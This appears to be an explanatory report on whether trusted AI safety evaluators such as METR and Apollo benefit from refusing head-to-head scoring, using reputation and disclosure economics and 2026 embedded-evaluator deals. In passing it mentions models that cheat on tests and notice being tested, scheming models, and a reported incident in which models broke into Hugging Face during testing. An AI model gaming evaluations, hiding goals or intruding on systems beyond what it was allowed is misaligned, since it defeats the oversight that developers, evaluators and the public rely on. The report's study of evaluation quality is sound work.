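# Do established AI safety evaluators benefit from refusing head-to-head scoring?

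## What AI safety evaluators do and what scoring them would mean

An AI safety evaluator is an organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's models or audits its safety practices. Evaluators typically test whether a model could help someone break into computer systems or build a biological weapon, whether it deceives its users, and whether its safeguards withstand determined attempts to bypass them. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, run similar tests themselves but also bring in outsiders, partly for expertise their staff lack and partly because few people would trust a company's claims about the safety of its own product.

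The field of AI safety evaluation is young and small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work in it full-time on frontier models. The paper's co-authors include staff of several evaluators, so this is partly the field's account of itself. Its political influence is growing. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes a race to become one of the trusted evaluators of American AI while companies wait for legislation, and reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing groups are too close to the companies they test. But almost nobody measures how often evaluators catch or miss dangerous flaws.

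### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies how close developers are to losing control of AI agents, which are models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. It publishes measurements of what agents can do and reviews developers' claims. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines Anthropic's argument that the models it developed posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR staff saw some unpublished material and judged that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion.

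METR gets nearly all its money from donors, and the rest includes a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use a lot of free model access from those companies, which its founder, Barnes, named in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* as one of the conflicting incentives METR still has.

Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, where a model pursues a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. It reports that it ran evaluations for all the major AI companies in 2025. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its non-profit home to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Venture investors provided a first round of funding, while philanthropists still fund its governance work and some of its research. It has also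 begun to build and sell tools for monitoring AI agents, and intends its first customers to be frontier AI companies. Apollo may therefore be trying to sell to the same developers whose models it tests.

Governments also run evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is by far the largest evaluator for which Brundage and colleagues give figures. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, compared with roughly 15 to 20 people at Apollo and 21 to 50 at METR. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has far fewer resources. Both government bodies test models before release. UK AISI wrote in an early post that the science was too young for an outside evaluation to certify a system as safe.

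Professional services firms make up the rest of the market, and their clients pay them a fee. The defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its customers, as Curi notes, and compliance firms and specialist start-ups do similar work. Most of their clients are ordinary businesses that want to know whether a product built on another company's model is fit for use, such as an AI agent that decides disputed insurance claims. Frontier developers hire conventional security auditors, but to evaluate the safety of their models they have mostly turned to the non-profits, Apollo and a few other specialists, and the government institutes.

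The work these organisations deliver varies widely. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, sorts outside assessments by what they do for the developer. Some confirm the developer's own work by re-running its tests or checking its reasoning. Others probe the model with the evaluator's own methods, including deliberate attacks on its safeguards. In a third kind, the evaluator contributes expertise, such as in biosecurity, to the developer's own testing team. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* divides its outside work in much the same way. The difference matters for scoring because a re-run test or a search for flaws can have a right answer, while advice on how to design a test usually doesn't.

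Developers provide the access and sometimes the funding, but many of the people who rely on the results work outside those companies. Brundage and colleagues list users, investors, insurers, policymakers, and the businesses and public agencies deciding whether to adopt a model. Few of them could repeat the evaluations, and most see only a summary. Developers often publish outside results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. These sometimes leave out the evaluator's name, and work that nobody can trace to an evaluator can hardly affect its reputation, for good or bad. Google DeepMind, for example, regularly mentions outside testing without naming the testers.

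### Scoring the evaluator rather than the model

Evaluators regularly score AI models. In the best-known example, METR's *Why donate?* reports that the length of task AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months over six years. Other groups grade developers on their published safety policies. Neither kind of score measures how likely METR, or any other evaluator, is to overlook something dangerous. Without that error rate, it is hard to know how much to trust an evaluation that finds no danger.

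Scoring an evaluator means testing its verdicts against ground truth, an independent way of knowing what the right verdict was. There are several ways to do this, each with a different source of ground truth.

**Head-to-head scoring** means giving several evaluators the same task with a known answer and publishing how each did. The organiser can create such a task by deliberately putting a defect, called a planted flaw, into some models and mixing them with sound ones. Each evaluator then gets two numbers. The detection rate is the share of real flaws it finds, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound models it wrongly flags. Both are needed because an evaluator that flagged every model would have a perfect detection rate. The evaluators also need equal time and equal access, or their scores will reflect the terms of their contracts rather than their skill.

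A **public track record** is a published list of an evaluator's past judgments set against what later proved true. The evidence comes from later events, such as an accident or outside researchers' discovery of an ability that the evaluator had said the model lacked. The judgments must be specific enough to be proved wrong. Almost no outcome would contradict "We consider the risk low", but a long run of statements like "We put the chance that someone bypasses this safeguard within three months at 5%" can be checked against how often the safeguards were bypassed. The list must also be complete, which confidentiality makes hard for an outsider to check. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working on, and they refer to it by a codename.

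In the least demanding form, **comparable reports**, evaluators answer the same questions with the same definitions and a similar scope, so that readers can compare their reports. This doesn't require knowing the truth about the model, so it can't show which evaluator was right. It yields an agreement rate, which is how often evaluators given the same evidence reach the same conclusion (statisticians call this inter-rater reliability). Brundage and colleagues suggest using this rate to measure audit quality. They also suggest re-performance, in which a second auditor repeats an audit with the same access to see whether the conclusion holds. Disagreement shows that at least one evaluator is wrong, but agreement doesn't show that they are right, because they may share a blind spot.

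Evaluators are not yet close to producing even comparable reports. They use different threat models (assumptions about who might cause harm, and how) and different scoring rules, and Brundage and colleagues conclude that this makes comparison between assessments "difficult or meaningless". The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, reports the same problem and attributes it to the lack of technical standards.

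### Why a good evaluator is hard to tell from a bad one

Evaluators are hard to score largely because their most common favourable result is finding nothing, which could mean that the model is safe or that the search was poor. Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour testers provoke is only a lower bound on the worst the system can do. The Frontier Model Forum lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common errors in safety arguments.

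Suppose two evaluators, Alder and Birch, each test the same hundred models, ten of which have a serious hidden flaw. Alder finds the flaw in nine of the ten and Birch in two, and neither raises a false alarm. Alder therefore reports "nothing found" 91 times and is wrong once, while Birch reports it 98 times and is wrong eight times. Their clean reports read exactly the same, but a buyer with one from Alder faces about a 1% chance that the flaw is there, while a buyer with one from Birch faces about an 8% chance, hardly better than the 10% before any test.

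Waiting for accidents would not expose Birch quickly either. Suppose each missed flaw has a one-in-twenty chance of causing a visible accident. After a hundred jobs and eight misses, Birch would still have about a two-in-three chance of having had no visible accidents. A hundred jobs is more frontier models than a small evaluator is likely to see in years. The rarer the catastrophe, the weaker a clean record is as evidence of skill. A test with twenty planted flaws would show the difference at once, because at the same detection rates Alder would find about eighteen and Birch about four.

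An evaluator's successes can be as hard to see as its failures, because when a developer repairs a problem the evaluator found, the harm never happens. British and American government testers have found safety problems that developers fixed before release, according to Brundage and colleagues. In cases like these, the evaluator can at least show the developer the flaw. A warning about a wider danger leaves less evidence. If a developer delays a release because an evaluator thought the model might escape its controls, nobody learns whether it would have. Published finds are also limited as evidence of skill because they don't show how many flaws the same evaluator missed.

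An evaluator's results also depend on the access it was given. Testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they sometimes get days with a model where they used to get weeks, and that they share a single connection with a cap on its use. The former METR researcher Lawrence Chan added that models increasingly cheat on tests and detect that they are being tested, so even a skilled evaluator may find nothing wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing, because the problem arose earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside developers instead. It has an interest in this proposal, since it was preparing for that role itself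 and OpenAI signed agreements of this kind with four assessors in November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The complaint about access still seems fair, because a competent evaluator can miss a flaw if it has only four days. But a poor evaluator can offer the same excuse, and an outsider who has not seen the contract cannot tell which kind of evaluator is offering it.

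### How buyers choose now

Without measurements, buyers choose evaluators by reputation. Fathom, an organisation that argues for shared standards in AI testing, interviewed people who run or work for evaluation firms for *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (July 2026). It found that the field works through reputation and personal networks, and that a very large company that wants an evaluation calls one of a handful of recognised names. Shea Brown, who heads the audit firm BABL AI, sympathised with clients, who "can't really tell who's legitimate" or which firms are competent. He said they can look at LinkedIn profiles, but an impressive profile does not show whether its owner has ever done an evaluation.

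Clients would struggle to compare firms even if they collected reports from several of them. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told Fathom that "AI audit" may mean either a check on a company's governance or a test for biased outcomes. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation start-up Humane Intelligence, works out with every client what a good result would be for their product. This probably makes for better evaluations, since a driving assistant and an insurance agent fail in different ways, but it also means that no two firms' results can be compared.

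The interviews need some caution, because the people Fathom quotes sell evaluations and could gain from the accreditation they call for. They also speak mostly of business clients, who buy evaluations occasionally and have little expertise. Frontier developers' staff, by contrast, understand the methods, work with the same few evaluators on successive models, and can check reported flaws themselves, so they may have a fair idea of which evaluators are good. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside evaluators' methods vary in quality and that developers should choose carefully, which assumes that developers can tell the difference. An insurer or a member of the public has little more than the evaluator's name to go on.

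### The question

An established evaluator is one that buyers already know and trust, and an entrant is a newer one without that standing. There is no documented case of an AI evaluator refusing head-to-head scoring. Evaluators go unscored today, but hardly anyone has offered to score them, so it would be unfair to infer a motive from the lack of scores.

Whether refusing head-to-head scoring is beneficial depends on which party is being considered. For an evaluator that charges fees, the benefit would be income. METR does not charge developers, so its benefit would be donations, access to unreleased models and attention from governments. New evaluators, developers and the public may also gain or lose, and their interests may differ from the established evaluator's and from one another's.

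Whether an established evaluator benefits from refusing also depends on the test and on whether rivals take it. While nobody takes a test, the evaluator keeps whatever advantage its name gives it without having to refuse anything. Refusal becomes a real choice only once a credible test exists and rivals are taking it, and the answer may change again if the test is crude and rewards the wrong skills. The answer may also change over time, since a decision that protects the next contract could look poor some years later, after a missed flaw has come to light or a regulator has made testing compulsory.

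Suppose someone offers a fair public test and other evaluators take it. Would an evaluator that developers and governments already trust end up with more money, access and influence by staying out than by taking part, both in the next round of contracts and over the years in which its mistakes might surface? Would the people who rely on its reports be better or worse off for its choice?

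## When an established evaluator gains from staying unscored

Economists studying similar choices in other markets developed two theories around 1980 that seem to give opposite answers. In the theory of reputation, a trusted seller earns extra income because buyers cannot judge quality for themselves, so it may earn less once they can. In the theory of disclosure, buyers assume the worst about a seller that hides its quality, so refusing to be scored hurts the seller. Which theory fits an AI evaluator depends mostly on what the evaluator knows about its own skill and what buyers conclude when it refuses.

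### What a trusted name is worth

A reputation premium is the extra income or access that a supplier gets because buyers trust its name. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) explains why competition doesn't remove it. Buyers in the paper's model cannot check quality before they pay. If careful work sells at cost, a seller earns nothing by doing it and can make a quick profit by selling cheap work at the same price. Buyers expect this, so they will pay only for cheap work. Careful work therefore sells only at a price far enough above cost that a seller who cheats loses more in future income than it saves. Klein and Leffler credit the idea to Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workmen because customers trusted them with precious metals.

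Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out how large the premium must be:

p(q) = c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q₀)]

Here p(q) is the price of work of quality q, c(q) is the cost of doing it, q₀ is the lowest quality on the market, and r is the interest rate between one job and the next. Suppose an evaluator does one job a year and the interest rate is 10%. If a thorough evaluation costs £400,000 and a superficial one £100,000, the price of a thorough one must be £430,000. An evaluator that cut corners would save £300,000 once but lose the £30,000 premium every year afterwards, and at 10% interest those lost premiums are also worth £300,000.

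This assumes that customers discover poor work within the year. Shapiro showed that the premium must be larger when they discover it late or only sometimes. If customers had only a one-in-ten chance of discovering poor work each year, the same evaluator would need a premium of £300,000 to stay careful. AI evaluation looks more like this case, because a missed flaw may cause no visible accident for years. If customers never discovered poor work, no premium would keep an evaluator careful, and a good reputation would reflect something else, such as well-known staff or an early start.

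A public test would expose poor work sooner. Shapiro noted that better information lowers the value of a good reputation, so even an evaluator that expects to score well could lose from being tested. Buyers who can look up its detection rate have less reason to pay extra for its name. Shapiro's model also shows that buyers gain from better information if it doesn't cost too much to provide.

An evaluator might therefore wish that no test existed, but this gives it a reason to refuse only if refusing stops or weakens the test. Dranove and Jin (2010) explain in their research review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, that some raters need the cooperation of the organisations they rate and others don't. The Leapfrog Group gets its data from hospitals, while *U.S. News & World Report* can rank colleges from public information. A test with planted flaws needs evaluators to take part, but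 anyone could compile a partial track record from an evaluator's published reports.

The premium doesn't show that an established evaluator is exploiting its position. In Shapiro's model, an entrant must at first sell careful work at the price of the cheapest work, because nobody yet has a reason to believe it is careful. In the example it would lose £300,000 on its first job, and the later premiums only repay that loss. Shapiro concluded that reputation need not keep entrants out, but allowed that it might if the first firms in a market had a special advantage. Established AI evaluators may have one, because part of their premium is access to unreleased models, which gives them experience as well as status.

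### Two evaluators and one buyer

An established evaluator (the incumbent) may have a lot to lose from a test, even if a loss is unlikely. In a simple example, a buyer hires whichever of two evaluators has the higher expected detection rate. Both charge the same fee, and neither raises false alarms. The incumbent's rate is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, so the buyer expects 0.7. The entrant's is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.4, so the buyer expects 0.6. For now, neither evaluator knows its own rate.

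Without a test, the incumbent wins every contract, and the buyer gets an expected detection rate of 0.70. If both evaluators take a perfectly accurate public test, there are four equally likely results.

| Incumbent's rate | Entrant's rate | The buyer hires | Detection rate the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | Incumbent | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | Incumbent | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | Entrant | 0.8 |
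| 0.5 | 0.4 | Incumbent | 0.5 |

The incumbent now wins 75% of the time, so it loses a quarter of its contracts by taking part, even though it is better than the entrant on average. The buyer's expected detection rate rises to 0.775, which would mean catching 75 more flaws across 1,000 flawed models.

This happens because a test can move the buyer's opinion of an evaluator up or down but cannot raise it on average. If the buyer expects 0.7 beforehand, the possible opinions afterwards must also average 0.7, as they do here, with equal chances of 0.9 and 0.5. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) uses this rule in a proof about what sellers disclose. An evaluator that the buyer already rates highly enough for the contract gains nothing from a higher rating and loses the contract if its rating falls below that level. An evaluator rated below that level has no contract to lose, so the test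 can only help it.

The argument depends on the winner taking everything. If donors funded each evaluator in proportion to its expected detection rate, the possible gains and losses from a test would cancel out, and an incumbent that didn't know its own rate would have no financial reason to avoid the test. Access to an unreleased model is closer to the winner-take-all example, because a developer brings in only a few evaluators and the rest get nothing.

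Evidence from other markets supports the prediction that newcomers have more to gain. *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, 2015) found that the "top rated seller" badge on eBay's British site increased demand more for sellers with shorter track records, and more in categories where few other sellers had it. The study used changes in sellers' badge status that came close to an experiment. Two examples from the car industry are weaker evidence because neither is a controlled comparison. Dranove and Jin repeat the conventional view that strong reviews in the magazine *Consumer Reports* were critical to Japanese carmakers' success in America in the 1970s. They also note that bad publicity can bring down an established brand, as happened after Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* described problems with the Chevrolet Corvair.

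An entrant's interests differ from the buyer's, though, because the entrant would do best with a test that is slightly too easy. For example, a test might report only pass or fail, and pass every entrant with a rate of 0.8 and just under a third of those with a rate of 0.4. An entrant that passes has an expected rate just above 0.7, which is enough to displace an untested incumbent. An entrant would pass this test about two-thirds of the time, whereas an accurate test would show it to be strong only half the time. The buyer gains almost nothing, because the new evaluator's expected rate is barely above the incumbent's 0.7. An incumbent may therefore have a valid reason to object to a test designed by its rivals.

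If only the entrant takes an accurate test, an incumbent at 0.7 beats an entrant that scores 0.4 and loses to one that scores 0.8, so it wins half the contracts. It would win three-quarters if it took the test too. Refusing is therefore the incumbent's best choice only until its rival has a score. Once an entrant has published a 0.8, the incumbent will lose if it stays untested, so it has nothing to lose by taking the test. The entrant wins half the contracts if only one of the two takes the test and a quarter if both do, so entrants that campaign for scoring may lose some of their enthusiasm if the incumbent agrees.

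### Why refusal can backfire

If nobody knows the true rates, as assumed so far, the incumbent's refusal gives the buyer no information. Now suppose the incumbent knows its own rate, perhaps because it has tested itself. An incumbent at 0.9 can safely take the public test, but one at 0.5 would lose the contract even to an untested entrant if it did. A buyer who understands this assumes that any incumbent that refuses has a rate of 0.5 and hires the entrant at 0.6, so the incumbent loses the contract it was trying to protect by refusing.

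Economists call this process unravelling. Good sellers disclose their quality, so buyers come to read silence as a sign of bad quality. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may state a minimum number or say nothing, but cannot lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, a buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer can conclude that the box is empty. Grossman found that this holds even for a monopolist whose customers have never bought from it before and never will again.

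Among many evaluators, the one with the highest detection rate would publish it first to avoid being grouped with the rest. The best of those still silent would then have the same reason to publish, and so on until only the worst was left, with nothing to gain by publishing.

Unravelling requires claims that are easy to make and check. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which a patient cannot easily verify. Evaluators' accounts of their own expertise are mostly also hard to verify. A detection rate from a test with planted flaws would be easier to check, like a count of apples. Until such a test exists, unravelling cannot start, and the lack of a score is not evidence against an evaluator.

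Grossman also considered sellers who cannot prove their quality but can offer a warranty, so that buyers read an incomplete warranty as a bad sign. An evaluator could promise to pay if a model it had cleared turned out to have a serious flaw, but this seems unlikely to replace testing. The damage from a catastrophe could far exceed what an evaluator with twenty staff could pay, and Dranove and Jin note that warranties are uncommon for professional services because customers struggle to judge their quality even after receiving them.

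Milgrom reached the same result as Grossman with a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product, and pointed out that it also requires the buyer to be able to tell when the salesman is withholding something. An evaluator could test itself in private and publish only a good result, and outsiders could not tell whether an evaluator that published nothing had done badly or had never run a test. An organiser could prevent this by announcing the entrants before anyone knew the scores.

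In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the data. The salesman reports the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst piece reported. Buyers could read an evaluator's list of its most impressive discoveries in the same way.

Unravelling also requires that strong sellers gain from disclosing. In Grossman's market they do, because a fuller box sells for a higher price. But in the example with two evaluators, an incumbent at 0.9 already wins every contract on reputation, so it has no reason to take the test unless buyers distrust evaluators that refuse. Two outcomes are therefore stable. If buyers infer nothing from a refusal, strong and weak incumbents can both refuse, so a refusal is in fact uninformative. If buyers distrust refusals, strong incumbents take the test and only weak ones refuse, which justifies the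 distrust. An entrant that publishes a score of 0.8 could move the market from the first outcome to the second, because a strong incumbent would then have to prove its quality to keep the contract.

Dranove and Jin concluded, from evidence mostly on healthcare, education and finance, that unravelling often fails to happen in practice. This means the theory's conditions often don't hold. Voluntary testing can still work. In 1894 American fire insurers set up the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical devices for a fee and gave makers of good ones a way to stand out.

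Whether the incumbent in the example gains from refusing depends mainly on what share of refusers buyers think are strong. A refuser's expected rate stays above the untested entrant's 0.6 as long as buyers believe that more than a quarter of refusers have a rate of 0.9. Several factors could keep that share above a quarter, and others could lead buyers to ignore it.

### Evaluators that do not know how good they are

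Most AI evaluators rarely find out which flaws they missed, so many may have only a vague idea of their detection rates, and an evaluator can't reveal a strength it doesn't know it has. An incumbent in this position refuses scoring to protect its contract, not to hide a bad result, so a buyer who understands this shouldn't treat the refusal as a score of 0.5.

Suppose half of all incumbents know their rates, and every incumbent that knows it is strong takes the test. The refusers are then the incumbents that know they are weak and those that don't know their rates. A third of the refusers are strong, so a refuser's expected rate is about 0.63, which is still enough to beat the untested entrant. Refusing becomes unsafe only if more than two-thirds of incumbents know their rates.

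Not knowing its own rate also has a downside for the evaluator. *Signalling with Career Concerns* (Chung and Eső, 2007) models a person, such as a manager or an artist, who is unsure of their own ability and chooses how informative a public test of it to take. Later they choose between a fixed income and one that depends on their true ability, so what they learn from the test could affect that choice. An evaluator deciding whether to specialise in biosecurity, or whether to accept liability for its verdicts, faces a similar choice. It could learn its rate from a private test instead, but if buyers came to assume that every serious evaluator had tested itself, ignorance would no longer protect evaluators that refused to be scored.

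### Costly tests and honest reasons to refuse

Strong incumbents may also refuse because the test costs too much. Suppose buyers pay £10,000 for each percentage point of expected detection rate, so an untested incumbent with an expected rate of 0.7 earns £700,000 and one with a proven rate of 0.9 earns £900,000. If buyers infer nothing from a refusal, a strong incumbent will pay up to £200,000 to take the test. If they assume that refusers are weak, it will pay up to £400,000, because refusing would cut its fee to £500,000. Above that price, nobody takes the test. For a small evaluator, most of the cost would be staff time that it could otherwise spend on a developer's new model.

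Some reasons for refusing have little to do with skill. An evaluator may have promised a developer to keep its methods confidential, or may have no staff free that month. Weak evaluators can give the same reasons as excuses. If every weak incumbent refuses, and more than a third of the strong ones refuse for innocent reasons, then more than a quarter of all refusers are strong, and refusing is safe for the weak ones. An organiser who wants refusals to be informative should therefore remove the excuses by paying for staff time, agreeing confidentiality terms and offering several dates.

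An inaccurate test gives strong evaluators a better reason to refuse scoring. If a test misclassifies strong and weak incumbents alike one time in five, a bad result lowers a typical incumbent's expected rate to 0.58, just below the entrant's. A strong incumbent that would have kept the contract on its reputation then has a 20% chance of losing it by taking the test. Weak incumbents may take the test in the hope of being misclassified, at least if buyers have started to distrust those that refuse, and volunteering is then poor evidence of strength.

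### Buyers who think well of silence

Unravelling requires buyers to be suspicious, and experiments suggest that many people are not suspicious enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information and receivers then acted. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average.

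In the two-evaluator example, suppose 40% of buyers treat a refusal as meaningless and the other 60% assume the worst. An incumbent that knows its detection rate is 0.5 would lose every contract by taking the test. By refusing, it keeps the trusting 40%. Those buyers get a detection rate of 0.5 instead of the 0.6 they could expect from the untested entrant. The sceptical buyers avoid this loss, so it falls on the buyers who know least about evaluators.

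The market for AI evaluation is much more complex than a laboratory game, and professional buyers can take advice. Frontier developers that keep using the same evaluators get some of the feedback that the experiment's receivers needed, although they may never hear about the flaws an evaluator missed. Insurers, policymakers and smaller businesses get much less. Refusal is probably safer for evaluators than for sellers whose customers soon discover what they have bought. A results table that listed the evaluators that declined alongside those that took part would at least make the refusals hard to overlook.

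### Evaluators too well known to need a test

The best evaluators might refuse head-to-head scoring because people who know their standing don't need proof of their quality. Declining to prove one's quality for this reason is called countersignalling. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002) showed in *Too Cool for School?* that it can be rational, using the example of a job applicant deciding whether to mention good school grades.

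Applicants in the example have low, medium or high ability, worth 400, 700 and 900 to the employer, and low and high ability are equally common. Medium and high applicants have good grades. Low applicants don't, and lying about their grades would cost them at least 300. The employer will also hear from a former boss, who praises high applicants, criticises low ones and is equally likely to praise or criticise medium ones. Suppose the employer believes only medium applicants mention their grades.

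A medium applicant who mentions their grades earns 700. One who keeps quiet earns either 900 or 400, depending on the reference, for an average of 650. Medium applicants therefore mention their grades. A high applicant can count on a good reference, and so earns 900 by keeping quiet and only 700 by mentioning grades. The high and low applicants both stay silent, as the employer believed.

By the same reasoning, a famous AI evaluator could leave a public test to middling rivals that need one and rely on developers who already know its work. This works only if developers have good independent information. When Feltovich and colleagues let the reference mislead the employer about a quarter of high and low applicants, a high applicant's average reward for silence fell to 712.5, barely more than the 700 for mentioning grades. A developer that has used an evaluator for years may have the equivalent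 of a reliable reference, but an insurer that knows only the evaluator's name may be unable to tell whether it is excellent or merely famous.

The kind of test also matters. School grades in this example separate low applicants from everyone else but cannot separate medium from high. A basic accreditation that most competent evaluators would pass is similar, so a leading evaluator might reasonably skip it. Head-to-head scoring, however, would show the leader ahead of the middling group. In the version with misleading references, a high applicant who could take an accurate test of ability would earn 900 instead of 712.5. Countersignalling is therefore a plausible reason to decline an easy certificate but a weak reason to decline a demanding comparison. In their own model, Feltovich and colleagues found that if proving oneself becomes so costly that medium types give up, high types have to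 start doing it, because silence no longer distinguishes them from medium types.

They also tested the idea on people in 1995, with two games that differed only in whether receivers got extra, imperfect information about the senders. Participants played both games almost the same way at first, but with experience, high types often countersignalled in the game with extra information and almost never did in the other. People can evidently learn to countersignal when the rewards are clear. The experiment doesn't show whether any AI evaluator has done so, and a weak evaluator would have good reason to present its refusal as confidence.

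### Buyers who want a clean report

All of this assumes that buyers want an accurate evaluator. But a developer that mainly wants a clean report to show others needs an evaluator that outsiders trust, and the evaluator's skill at finding flaws is an inconvenience for that developer.

Suppose one model in ten has a serious flaw, and outsiders believe that an established evaluator that has never been scored detects such flaws 70% of the time. When it reports finding nothing, they put the remaining chance of a flaw at about 3.2%. If its true detection rate is 50%, the chance is about 5.3%. The developer benefits from this gap because a flawed model gets a clean report half the time, while outsiders think this happens only 30% of the time. A published score of 50% would remove that benefit. A score of 90% would make each clean report more convincing, but only one flawed model in ten would receive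 one. Such a developer would therefore prefer a well-known evaluator with modest skill and no published score.

Refusing to take a test would then attract business. Economists have modeled a similar problem in credit rating, where the company being rated chooses and pays the agency. Not all frontier developers behave this way. Some have fixed problems that outside testers found before release, and a developer that expects to bear the losses from an accident wants to know about flaws. The incentive to refuse is strongest where someone else bears those losses. It weakens if the people relying on the report, such as insurers or regulators, accept only evaluators with published scores.

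### What each explanation predicts

Evaluators may give the same public reason for refusing in all these situations, so their behaviour is better evidence than their statements. If the leading evaluators volunteer first and the middling ones hold back, unravelling has probably begun, whereas countersignalling would produce the opposite pattern. An incumbent's response to an entrant's good published score is also a clue. An incumbent that was unsure of its own quality now has a reason to join, while one that knows it is weak still has a reason to stay away if it has trusting customers to keep.

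| Situation | Who refuses | Who volunteers | What happens to refusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credible test exists | Nobody, because there is nothing to refuse | Nobody | Incumbents keep the advantage of their names |
| Evaluators know their own rates, and buyers distrust refusals | Weak incumbents | Strong incumbents | They lose contracts, even to untested entrants |
| Incumbents do not know their own rates | Incumbents, while their rivals have no scores | Entrants | They keep their contracts until an entrant publishes a better score than buyers expect of them |
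| The test is expensive or often wrong | Incumbents of every quality | Entrants that can afford it | They lose little, because buyers know that strong evaluators refuse too |
| Many buyers read nothing into a refusal | Weak incumbents | Strong incumbents that want the sceptical buyers | They keep the trusting buyers and lose the sceptical ones |
| Buyers have good independent information, and the test is easy | The best evaluators and the worst | Middling evaluators | The best lose nothing, and the worst do badly with buyers who know their work |
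| The buyer wants a clean report | Evaluators with good names and modest skill | Evaluators whose customers want accuracy | They gain business, until insurers or regulators insist on scores |

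## How AI evaluators compete and report in 2025 and 2026

There is no public record of an AI evaluator refusing, agreeing to or proposing a head-to-head comparison with its rivals. No credible test for such a comparison exists yet, so evaluators have nothing to refuse, and the evidence about their motives is indirect. Most of it dates from the autumn of 2026, when developers began to let evaluators work inside their companies and evaluators announced what terms they wanted.

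### What people in the field have said about judging evaluators

The closest thing to an invitation to be scored came from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much as they can of the evidence behind their conclusions, partly so that outsiders can evaluate the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether it investigated well, and a developer could get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

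Cotra is describing something like peer review, in which other scientists read a report and decide whether the evidence supports its conclusion. This would expose poor reasoning, but it can't produce a detection rate, because a flaw that the evaluator never noticed won't appear in the report. Cotra also admits that METR isn't fully open. Its report on the Hugging Face incident had an appendix on methods but left out the prompts and the code, so outsiders can follow the analysis but not rerun it.

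Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, came closer to asking for tests when she said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluation work, so Hugging Face may be entering the field, and new evaluators are the most likely to gain from tests. But one remark is weak support for the theory.

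The harshest public challenge to METR questioned its independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. Such a review could show whether METR is too close to the companies it assesses, but it wouldn't measure how many flaws METR finds.

### Who got access in autumn 2026

In September 2026 the heads of several frontier developers called for embedded evaluators, outside evaluators whose staff get access close to that of the developer's own employees. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team this kind of access. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require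 them to remove some sensitive information.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a deal in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend). METR and Apollo already do much of this, so they now compete with a far richer company that is well known in another industry.

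A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo, Transluce (a non-profit that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that tries to explain models' behaviour from their internal workings). All four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator examines | Limits on what it can publish |
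|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The risks from Anthropic's models, including how far AI is speeding up its research | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on trial and reward, and probably later its system for monitoring AI agents | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI can redact confidential information, and Apollo needs its confirmation or independent proof to publish what employees say |
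| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, by analysing the models' internal workings | OpenAI can redact confidential information, and its own researchers are the main audience |

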